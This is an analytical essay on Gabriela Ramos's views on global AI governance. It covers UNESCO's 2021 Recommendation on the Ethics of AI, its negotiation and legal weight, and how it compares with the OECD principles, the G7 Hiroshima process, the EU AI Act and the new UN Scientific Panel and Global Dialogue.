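# Gabriela Ramos on the global governance of AI and the role of the United Nations

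## Who Gabriela Ramos is and which institutions she speaks about

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist and diplomat. From 2020 to 2025 she led the work on AI ethics at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Before that she spent about two decades at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards for them. She writes and speaks about how countries should coordinate their rules on AI. No treaty on AI binds all countries. Instead, there are declarations, codes of conduct, one large regional law and several UN forums, with different members and very different legal weight.

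Much of her argument starts from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), which the agency's member states adopted in November 2021. It is soft law, a set of agreed international principles that states promise to follow but cannot be legally compelled to obey.

### From the OECD to UNESCO

Ramos began her career in the Mexican government, including its foreign service. She later ran the OECD's office for Mexico and Latin America, and in 2008 she became chief of staff to the OECD's Secretary-General. She was also the organisation's "sherpa" to the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, and to the G20, which adds China, India, Brazil and other big economies. Sherpas are the envoys who negotiate a summit's declaration before the leaders arrive.

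According to the World Economic Forum's biographical page, *Gabriela Ramos*, her G20 work "contributed" to international tax reform and the adoption of principles on AI. That seems the right word for an envoy, since the governments themselves had to agree. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and in June the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them, which extended a text written by rich countries to governments outside the OECD. In *From code to cooperation*, a newspaper article about South Africa's G20 presidency, Ramos (2025) cited her time as a sherpa as the reason for her confidence in the G20.

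In 2020 Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed Ramos Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences. The job covered inequality, gender, racism and the ethics of science, which included AI. In 2025 Mexico nominated her to succeed Azoulay. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Candidates for next Director-General of UNESCO announced* (2025) lists her as one of three candidates, alongside Khaled El-Enany of Egypt and Firmin Edouard Matoko of Congo. Bab Masr (2025) reported that Mexico withdrew her candidacy in a letter dated 21 August 2025. UNESCO's Executive Board nominated El-Enany that October.

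Ramos is now a Senior Fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a Research Affiliate at the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos*. The change of employer matters when interpreting her statements, because up to 2025 she was defending a text that her own department had helped to produce, and in the last months she was also campaigning for the top job. Her statements now carry no official weight.

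### How UNESCO made the Recommendation

UNESCO's member states meet every two years as the General Conference, which can issue two kinds of international standard. Conventions are treaties that bind the states that ratify them, while recommendations are not ratified. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention and a simple majority to adopt a recommendation. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) explains that the General Conference uses recommendations to set out principles and invite states to apply them, hoping to influence national laws and practices.

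The AI project began before Ramos's appointment. Azoulay launched it in 2018, according to the press release reprinted in The Living Library's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement on the Ethics*. UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science wrote a preliminary study in 2019, and that November the General Conference ordered a draft for its next session. Ramos writes that she led UNESCO's work in "developing and deploying" the framework, which fits the negotiation and what followed but not the decision to have a framework. She credits Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African professor, with leading the drafting.

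In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts, chosen for geographical balance. They wrote their first version in six weeks. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records that they revised it after a public consultation that summer, with support from the Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences. Governments received the draft in September, and 48 member states sent comments.

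Member states then took over the draft. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), government experts from 102 member states met online in April and June 2021. The April session covered only a small part of the draft, so delegates added three weeks of consultations before the June session. They went through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in a little over forty hours, or about eight minutes per amendment. Delegates could not make decisions in these consultations, so the June session still had to approve the paragraphs one by one.

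Some of the disagreements were about rights. Several delegations wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the meeting agreed to stop calling access to information a right but continued to call privacy one. Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights", but the other delegations kept it. Singapore worried about a sentence saying that transparency may require sharing code or datasets, because it did not specify who would receive them. Japan thought it was too early to rule out legal personality for AI systems, but the text does rule it out.

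Negotiators could keep stronger wording because the text was not binding. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, arguing that the text was non-binding and that everyone understood each country's laws would be respected anyway. The request might well have succeeded in a treaty negotiation.

Russia also objected to the passages on assessing countries and AI systems, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's role. Ramos, then Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, answered that UNESCO was there to offer practical tools and had long worked with interested states to apply its standards. Delegates had already added the words "interested Member States" to one of the disputed paragraphs, and no country has to submit to an assessment.

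### What the text contains

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. The text, published in 2022, has three layers, ordered from abstract to practical.

At the top are four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and life in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The fourth draws on Ubuntu, the southern African philosophy that a person is a person through other people. (The British delegation had asked where it came from.)

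Ten principles follow:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- governance that adapts and involves many stakeholders

Most of these are familiar from other sets of AI principles, but a few sentences go further. The text says that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to them. When principles conflict, it calls for an assessment of the case at hand that respects proportionality and human rights, and does not rank the principles.

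The third layer, the longest and least usual, sets out eleven areas in which governments should act: ethical impact assessment, governance, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. It covers details such as retraining for workers at risk, rules for companion robots and the abuse of market dominance. It also provides for the readiness assessment, UNESCO's method for examining whether a country has the laws, institutions and skills to apply all this.

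The Recommendation contains no fixed definition of AI because any definition was expected to become outdated. It instead describes AI systems by their capacity to process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". This loose description was written a year before ChatGPT appeared and still covers the systems that came after.

### What it obliges a state to do

The operative clause recommends that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislation or other measures their constitutions allow. A government that permits social scoring therefore breaks no duty under the Recommendation, though it may breach human rights treaties it has ratified.

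UNESCO members do have two procedural duties, which are binding because they are in UNESCO's Constitution, a treaty. Each member must submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities, the bodies that could act on it, within a year of the close of the General Conference session that adopted it. The deadline for this text was 24 November 2022. Each member must also report to UNESCO on the action it has taken, at times set by the General Conference, generally every four years. The authorities don't have to act on the text, and a member may report that they took no action. A member that falls too far behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Conference, but the Constitution sets no such penalty for failing to report.

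That leaves persuasion. A government that has publicly agreed to a standard may find it awkward to ignore, and its critics can quote the standard back at it. Journalists raised the weakness of this approach at the launch. UNESCO officials replied that member states knew the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). Their reply was about intentions. Determining whether states have changed their laws and institutions because of the text requires evidence beyond its legal form.

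### 193 states or 194

Ramos describes the Recommendation as "adopted unanimously by all 194 member states", and her Oxford profile also gives the figure 194. That number is wrong for 2021, when UNESCO had 193 members and gave that figure in its own press release. The United States was not a member because it had left the agency during Donald Trump's first presidency, and UNESCO's rapporteur listed it in 2021 as a non-member observer.

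The United States rejoined under President Biden, about two years before July 2025 according to Michigan Public (2025), which brought the membership to 194. By October 2025 the French Foreign Ministry's *Khaled El-Enany nominated for Director-General of UNESCO* (2025) was using the new total. Ramos has evidently applied this later total to the earlier vote. It is an easy mistake, but it wrongly counts the United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, among the states that adopted the text. The Recommendation has been addressed to the United States only since it rejoined, after the adoption.

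"Unanimously" here means that the General Conference adopted the text by acclamation, without counting votes, because nobody insisted on a count. This is good evidence that no member wanted to block the Recommendation, but weaker evidence that they all agreed with every line, since Russia, Iran, Singapore and others had put reservations on record five months earlier.

As of early December 2026, the United States is about to leave UNESCO again. The US government notified the agency of its withdrawal on 22 July 2025, and a State Department spokesperson called involvement in UNESCO "not in the national interest". Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States remains a full member until 31 December 2026, as Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reported. There has been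 no sign of a reversal. On 30 September 2026, the Chinese news outlet Huanqiu (环球网) still counted UNESCO among the bodies that Washington had announced it would leave, in *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026). Once the withdrawal takes effect, even the duty to report will no longer apply to the United States.

### The other institutions

UNESCO is one of many bodies working on AI governance. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's advisers, refers to hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, and concludes that none could be "truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage". A handful of these recur in Ramos's arguments or are directly relevant to them.

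The OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima process come from groups of mostly rich countries. The Principles, issued in 2019 and revised in 2024, are an OECD recommendation and, like UNESCO's text, soft law. The OECD has 38 members today, and some non-members have also signed up to the Principles. The G7 began the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies and other organisations that develop advanced AI.

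The EU AI Act is the exception because it is binding law. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages across the EU's 27 member states. It sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses and enforces them with fines. It also applies to companies based outside the EU if they sell into the EU market.

The rest belong to the United Nations itself. The High-Level Advisory Body on AI was a group of some forty experts whom the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2023; it could only advise, and it finished its work with *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The same month the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation with a chapter on AI. (The UN also has 193 members, but the list differs from UNESCO's in 2021, and the United States is on it.)

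In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created two further bodies with a single resolution. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it brings. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules that bind a state or a company.

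## How the UNESCO Recommendation relates to the OECD, G7 and EU rules

Ramos's interest in international rules follows from her earlier conviction that governments have to steer AI and cannot leave that to the companies that build it. She argued this in an article written with the economist Mariana Mazzucato in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out.

### Why Ramos wants governments to steer AI

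In *AI in the Common Interest*, Ramos and Mazzucato write that a few powerful players dominate AI development and data, and that China and the United States accounted for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021. Without effective rules, they expect AI to widen inequality, for example through welfare algorithms that discriminate against families in need. Because public money supports the industry, they think the public should share in the rewards. They also think waiting for a disaster would cost more than acting early. Taxpayers paid heavily after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic, and with AI a rescue after the fact might not work at all.

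They argue that governments should attach conditions to public funding, require large technology companies to be more open, and rebuild expertise inside ministries so that they don't depend on contractors for sensitive systems. They predict that the private sector "can and will join" the effort if governments do this, but they offer no evidence.

Conditions on funding give most governments little influence over AI because they fund little of it. They can still decide which AI systems to buy and which to allow on their markets, and an agreed international standard could help them do so. The article also acknowledges that governments may abuse the AI they are supposed to steer, since some public authorities already use facial recognition to monitor dissidents.

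In an April 2023 interview with the journalist González Pascual, Ramos said that the question was how to regulate AI, not whether to. She argued that technology, like medicines, should have to pass quality standards before it goes on sale. Márquez (2023) reported in *Gabriela Ramos, Unesco* that Ramos repeated the point that August at a film festival in Guanajuato. There she asked for an "ethical impact assessment" before a product's launch, and complained that ChatGPT had come out before anyone knew whether it was secure enough.

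Before a medicine can be sold, it goes through agreed trials, and an authority judges the results and can refuse approval. The Recommendation asks governments to introduce ethical impact assessments, which are similar to those trials, but it creates no authority that could keep a product off the market. These assessments are also harder to design than drug trials. Doctors can test a drug for its stated use by measuring whether patients recover, but a chatbot has thousands of uses, and Ramos wants the assessment to cover freedoms, rights and inclusion as well as safety.

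### The four instruments compared

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 AI documents from international bodies, including the OECD, UNESCO and the EU. The EU AI Act was the only regulation among them. The table adds the Hiroshima process, which was not in that sample.

| | The Recommendation | OECD AI Principles | Hiroshima process | EU AI Act |
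|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | UNESCO's 193 members in 2021, which did not include the United States | 38 OECD members and eight other countries | The G7 | The EU, for its 27 member states |
| Whom it addresses | Governments, with guidance for companies and others | Governments, with principles for those who develop or run AI | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU |
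| What it requires | Four values, ten principles and policies in eleven areas, all voluntary | Five principles and five policy recommendations, all voluntary | Eleven actions, such as testing for risks before release, all voluntary | No use of nine banned practices; strict duties for high-risk systems; some duties of transparency |
| How compliance is checked | Governments report to UNESCO, generally every four years | The OECD collects and compares national policies | Companies can publish reports through the OECD | National authorities and the European Commission investigate |
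| What follows a breach | Criticism | Criticism | Criticism | Orders to stop, and fines |

In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that now has 44 members. Six of them, including India, Brazil and Senegal, are not in the OECD.

The OECD also runs the reporting scheme for the G7 code of conduct. Companies use the scheme to describe how they assess and reduce the risks of their systems. Yoichi Iida, a former Japanese official who chairs the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, described the scheme at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference. According to the transcript, IGF's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), the OECD published 20 company reports on its website on 22 April 2025. Iida admitted that the reports were a little difficult to read and understand. Lucia Russo, an OECD economist,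 said that the scheme demonstrates that companies are acting on the principles. That seems too generous, because the companies write the reports themselves and choose whether to submit one.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the first bans under the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025 and most penalty provisions since August 2025, with broader enforcement from August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were also due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties now start in December 2027 for most high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

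Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026. This poses a practical problem for Ramos's comparison with medicines. A drug regulator can reject an application because there is agreement on what a clinical trial has to show, whereas the EU required testing before there was agreement on the tests. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not change those demands.

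### A government that buys a social scoring system

Suppose a city government buys software that scores every resident on unpaid fines, neighbours' complaints and social media posts. The city then uses the scores to decide who gets public housing.

The Recommendation's sentence against social scoring directly covers this case. If the country belongs to UNESCO, residents and journalists can cite it to the city, but they can't sue the city for violating it, and UNESCO can't order the city to stop.

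The OECD AI Principles don't mention social scoring. They include respect for human rights, fairness and privacy, and a critic could reasonably argue that the housing scores violate all three. The city could reply that its system is fair and that it has protected the data, and nothing in the Principles would settle the argument.

The G7 code doesn't mention social scoring either, and it is written for the developer, not the city. Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to human rights. The G7 used "advanced" to mean foundation models (large general-purpose models) and generative AI, so a scoring program built on ordinary statistics would probably fall outside the code.

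The EU AI Act makes the purchase illegal if the city is in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists social scoring among nine banned practices. The ban applies to both the company that sells the system and the city that uses it, and the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect it. It is narrower than the sentence in the Recommendation, because it covers only scores that lead to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. It would very likely cover refusing someone a flat because of their social media posts, but it might not cover a score that a tax office uses only to select returns for audit.

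Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The city may escape a fine, though, because the Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, which leaves a gap in enforcement against governments. The city would still have to stop using the system. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that residents can also rely on the Act in national courts because it is an EU regulation.

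The result changes if the city is outside the EU. The Act is binding, but it covers only systems that companies put on the EU market or whose output someone uses in the EU. A European company therefore appears to be free to sell scoring software to a city elsewhere for use only there. The Recommendation, which is voluntary, does cover such exports. It states that developers from countries with ethical standards on AI should respect those standards when they export to countries without them.

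### How the instruments are connected

Like the G20, the EU borrowed wording from the OECD. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the one the OECD revised in 2023. A law that imposes fines needs a fixed definition, which the Recommendation does not provide.

UNESCO's clearest link to the EU AI Act is a joint project on supervising AI, which it launched with the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure in October 2023, when the Act was still a draft. The Dutch authority's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023) sets out the division of work. UNESCO would survey how countries supervise AI, write case studies and train officials. The Dutch authority would put UNESCO in touch with regulators elsewhere in the EU, and the Commission would pay. Ramos said at the launch that governance frameworks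 need a basis in "the ethical and moral values we all hold dear".

The project ran until December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, more than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended training in person. One case study covered an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits. Of those who gave feedback, 97% said that the training addressed their needs. These figures are evidence that officials wanted the training, but they don't measure whether officials now supervise AI any better. The demand came from the EU AI Act, which gave national authorities new duties. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* found that about two thirds of the countries it mapped had divided enforcement among existing bodies, such as data protection agencies and financial supervisors. Many of these bodies are presumably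 new to AI.

The project also helped create a wider network of supervisory authorities, which UNESCO launched in Bangkok in June 2025. Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, announced it as a central platform to help regulators develop "effective and coherent" AI policies, according to The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics*. The network's members, which include data protection and cybersecurity authorities as well as AI regulators, exchange experience and get access to training materials. Any powers they have come from their own national laws.

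So far the network has few African members. In March 2026 UNESCO held an information session in Gabon to recruit more, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), a newsletter item from a Shanghai university. A UNESCO official there said that Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join. The network was then nine months old, which may be the only reason it had so few African members. But with so few, it can't yet pass on much of what African regulators have learned.

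Ramos also sees the G20 as a channel for UNESCO's work. In her June 2025 article, she called it "the leading forum for international economic cooperation" and wrote that insights from UNESCO's work were informing its agenda under South Africa's presidency. The G20 took up the OECD's principles in 2019, but this produced another political commitment with no legal force. The G20 could still help UNESCO by drawing heads of government's attention to the Recommendation.

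### Do they complement one another?

Ramos seems to see these instruments as complementary. In *AI in the Common Interest*, Ramos and Mazzucato mentioned the Recommendation and then welcomed the EU's planned "holistic framework" as a sign that key players were taking responsibility. Her remarks at the Dutch launch suggest that shared values come first and that laws and regulators build on them.

Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO was blunter about the earlier efforts. In *La UNESCO y el marco ético mundial para la IA*, Feinholz (2024) described the codes of the OECD, the European Commission and others as a patchwork, written with different aims by bodies with very small memberships. She wrote that UNESCO's members wanted a global standard to harmonise this growing number of strategies. It is doubtful that the Recommendation did so, because the G7 added its own code two years later.

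At the 2025 IGF session, Melinda Claybaugh, a policy director at Meta, complained of an "incredible proliferation" of frameworks and asked governments to avoid further duplication. Meta has an obvious interest in facing fewer rules, but she also said that the frameworks largely agree at a high level, which supports her point about duplication. The OECD AI Principles and the Recommendation both include transparency, accountability, fairness and respect for human rights. A government that had adopted one would find little new in the general principles of the other, though UNESCO's chapters on specific policies go much further.

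Some of this agreement is deliberate. Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission, told the same session that the EU takes part in international talks partly to keep their conclusions from conflicting with its own law. So binding law also influences soft law. He also estimated that the EU AI Act would leave 80 to 85% of AI systems unaffected. That is a good reason to have both kinds of instrument, since a voluntary standard can cover systems that lawmakers consider too harmless to regulate, as well as countries with no AI law.

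Most of these instruments are not legally binding, and Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that this limits their practical effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI that would bind the states that ratify it. As of March 2026, none of its signatories had ratified it, according to the same study.

Defenders of soft law reply that it is quicker to agree and can become binding later, when national parliaments borrow from it. The G7 finished its code within a year of starting, while the EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will not take full effect until August 2028. The OECD's definition of AI supports the second claim, as it went from a voluntary text into a law with fines. Iida offered Japan as another case, saying that its 2025 AI law contains many reflections of the OECD AI Principles. As a former Japanese official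 who chairs an OECD committee, he has reason to see the connection. But Japan's law mainly promotes AI and imposes no fines, so a principle can enter national law and still be unenforceable.

The evidence for the Recommendation is weaker. Its position on social scoring matches the EU's ban, but the Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted their text. The negotiations overlapped, so the similarity doesn't show that UNESCO influenced the EU. There is also evidence that governments can support the Recommendation without intending to follow it. When it was adopted, Inter Press Service pointed out that its supporters included states known to use AI for mass surveillance.

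Ramos wrote in 2025 that the Recommendation was "already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries". Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* gave a similar figure, over 70, for the countries then taking part in UNESCO's readiness assessments. If she was counting those countries, her figure shows how many governments had agreed to examine their own laws and institutions, and some of them may not have changed anything yet. When UNESCO launched its Observatory in February 2024, Ramos had already told the journalist Arévalo that it should be a kind of mirror, showing what states really do beyond their grand declarations.

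## What Ramos wants the United Nations to do

While at UNESCO, Ramos also helped coordinate work on AI across the UN system, whose dozens of agencies have their own mandates and budgets. She gave her fullest account of how international cooperation should work in a 2025 interview, while she was running for director-general of UNESCO.

### The working group and its white paper

In October 2020 a committee of senior UN officials created an inter-agency working group on AI, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. UNESCO and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, led the group. In 2024 Ramos and Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, co-chaired it. The group helps agencies share information, build expertise and cooperate when they advise governments.

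Ramos and Lamanauskas presented the group's white paper to the committee in March 2024. The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) draws on a survey of 45 UN bodies and interviews with ten of them. These bodies named over 50 laws and other instruments that apply to AI or related areas, including human rights treaties, labour standards and copyright rules. The Recommendation is one of the few written specifically for AI. Ramos told the committee that the instruments the bodies had named were a strong foundation for further rules, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024).

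That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agencies nominated the instruments themselves and the paper does not assess their quality. A labour convention may protect a worker dismissed by an algorithm, but it does not specify what a company should test before releasing a powerful model. Lamanauskas acknowledged gaps, for example in international security.

The working group proposed that the UN present its instruments to governments as a single toolbox, hire more AI specialists and expand the observatories that collect good practice. It also suggested "sandboxes", supervised trials in which countries could develop common ways to assess risk. It preferred a "network of networks", in which each agency handles AI in its own field, and didn't propose a new global regulator. After looking at the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, it warned that AI is more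 decentralised than any of these. (Inspectors can visit a reactor, but anyone with enough computers can run a copied model.) UN agencies have an obvious interest in recommending an approach that relies on them, though the point about decentralisation is fair.

### From a proposal to a Scientific Panel

The Advisory Body, which received the white paper, also wanted new institutions. In its 2024 report, it blamed the existing patchwork of AI governance for problems of representation, coordination and implementation. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and several other bodies, including a small AI office inside the UN. UN Secretary-General Guterres supported all of these proposals, according to a UN press release.

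In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to the panel and the dialogue, but not to the office. Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in a speech launching the Global Dialogue in September 2025. UNESCO could dispute that, since all its members, which did not then include the United States, had adopted the Recommendation three years before the Compact.

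The Compact left the details open, and governments spent most of 2025 on them. The United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* lists a first draft in March and four revisions by mid-July. One dispute was over who would choose the scientists. The first revision provided for an independent committee to help select them, but the second gave governments more control. The second revision also left companies and civil society only a single session of the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, called this "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, refused to support the draft for different reasons. They wanted governments to stay in charge and poorer countries to get more help writing their own AI policies.

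The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. It did not reach consensus on the Scientific Panel's 40 members, whom it approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The Panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues summarise it in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Panel found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

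This protects the scientists, but someone else has to turn their findings into policy. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, led the Geneva discussions on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats work separately and ask for a formal channel between the Panel and the Dialogue.

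Ramos does not appear to have commented publicly on the Panel. The white paper she presented argued in general terms for such a body, because independent assessments by experts from many fields add legitimacy and help governments agree.

### The first Global Dialogue and UNESCO's part in it

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

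UNESCO helped to run the meeting. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening, lists the ITU's Secretary-General, UNESCO's Director-General and the UN's special envoy for digital technologies as heads of the joint secretariat. In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly also asked Guterres to draw on the inter-agency working group that Ramos had co-chaired. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, that group was temporary at first but is now permanent and has over 50 members, so the coordination she worked on has continued without her. But a secretariat prepares meetings and has no vote in them, and the Assembly told the UN to find the support "within existing resources", which means no new money.

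The main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw agreement emerging: AI has great promise if countries weigh the risks and build capacity; gaps in computing power, data and skills affect who benefits; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone. It's hard to imagine a delegation objecting to any of these points, and none of them commits a government to do anything.

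In the more than 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that experts were also divided at a closed meeting later in July. Several saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

### The 2025 interview

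Ramos set out her approach in *Interview with Gabriela Ramos* (2025), published in the Indian journal Development Cooperation Review. The journal describes her as a former UNESCO official and notes that her views are personal, but parts of the interview read like a campaign speech.

Ramos blames disinformation and populist leaders for the loss of trust in international institutions, but says the root cause is that many people feel left behind, and that institutions have to acknowledge this. She admits that there is waste, and at UNESCO she wants tighter financial tracking, better recruitment and closer work with other agencies. As an example of such work, she cites the Global Digital Compact, where she says UNESCO "coordinated closely" with the ITU and the UN's development programme, UNDP, "instead of duplicating efforts".

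The joint secretariat supports part of this claim, since UNESCO and the ITU now share the work, but it doesn't show that duplication has ended. In the week of the first Global Dialogue, Geneva also hosted the ITU's AI for Good summit, the first meeting of a new ITU commission of company bosses and heads of state, and a UN forum on the information society. All dealt with AI or digital policy, and a small country's delegation would have struggled to follow them all.

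Ramos says the world "absolutely" needs more coalitions on particular issues. She calls it "an illusion to think you can broker universal, consensual agreements" that are also ambitious when major players don't support them. She argues that nobody can force unwilling governments to act, but that they shouldn't be allowed to stop the others. She therefore wants willing countries to go first and hope to bring in the rest when conditions improve. She sees this approach, known as variable geometry, as "agility and experimentalism" rather than fragmentation. She expects the results to attract latecomers and start a "race to the top".

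Her main example is UNESCO's work on racism. She looked at whether countries had the right laws and institutions and how much effort they were making, rather than listing each country's wrongdoing, which she thought would turn into finger-pointing. That led to an annual forum with 80 participating countries and a network of 25 committed officials. She says she wishes she could count 194 countries, but "we move forward with those countries on board". On AI, she points to the 70 countries then working on readiness assessments and learning from one another, and concedes that UNESCO is perhaps "not yet governing the big global platforms".

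Ramos sees UNESCO's own task as being a "moral compass". For each new technology, it should ask who wins, who loses, whether it includes everyone and whether it strengthens human rights. She makes a similar case in her campaign statement, quoted in Daily FT's *Leading UNESCO with inclusiveness, innovation and impact*, and credits UNESCO with the "legitimacy, reach and moral authority to act".

A compass of this kind only works if people trust the organization providing it. UNESCO's claim to moral authority rests largely on its near-universal membership, which is about to shrink when the United States leaves. UNESCO's questions are useful to a government that has not yet thought about them, but they help less when governments have already done so and disagree, as they did over privacy and human rights in the 2021 negotiations.

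### Variable geometry and a universal standard

In the same interview Ramos calls the Recommendation "the most universal and ambitious global standard", which seems to conflict with her calling ambitious universal agreements an illusion. The two statements are consistent if the coalitions exist to carry out a text that everyone has already adopted. All UNESCO's members approved the Recommendation in 2021, and about 70 countries then went ahead with the assessments. A country that joins later accepts the same text and doesn't have to accept rules that others wrote without it.

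This works less well for new rules. The Recommendation won universal support within UNESCO, but it was voluntary and the United States was not a member at the time, so it is a poor precedent for a binding agreement that includes all the major powers. Ramos's other example is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which nearly every country joined, but each sets its own target for cutting emissions. Both won such broad support by leaving the hardest decisions to each country.

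The kind of problem a coalition takes on also matters. If 25 countries strengthen their laws against racism or on data protection, their residents benefit whatever other governments do. But a country's own laws can't protect it from a cyberattack by an AI system that a company built elsewhere under looser rules. The Scientific Panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so a coalition without those two countries would have about a tenth of that computing power.

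Ramos accepts that "the outcomes won't be global" if major countries stay out. Her defenders could add that a coalition has some power over foreign companies because it controls access to its own markets. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that being able to switch off a foreign company's AI models in an emergency should be "a condition of the sale". President Macron of France wanted companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety, before they could enter a market. The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed it although the US government had not. A coalition can therefore influence some American developers without the US government's participation. However, conditions of sale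 don't affect models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories.

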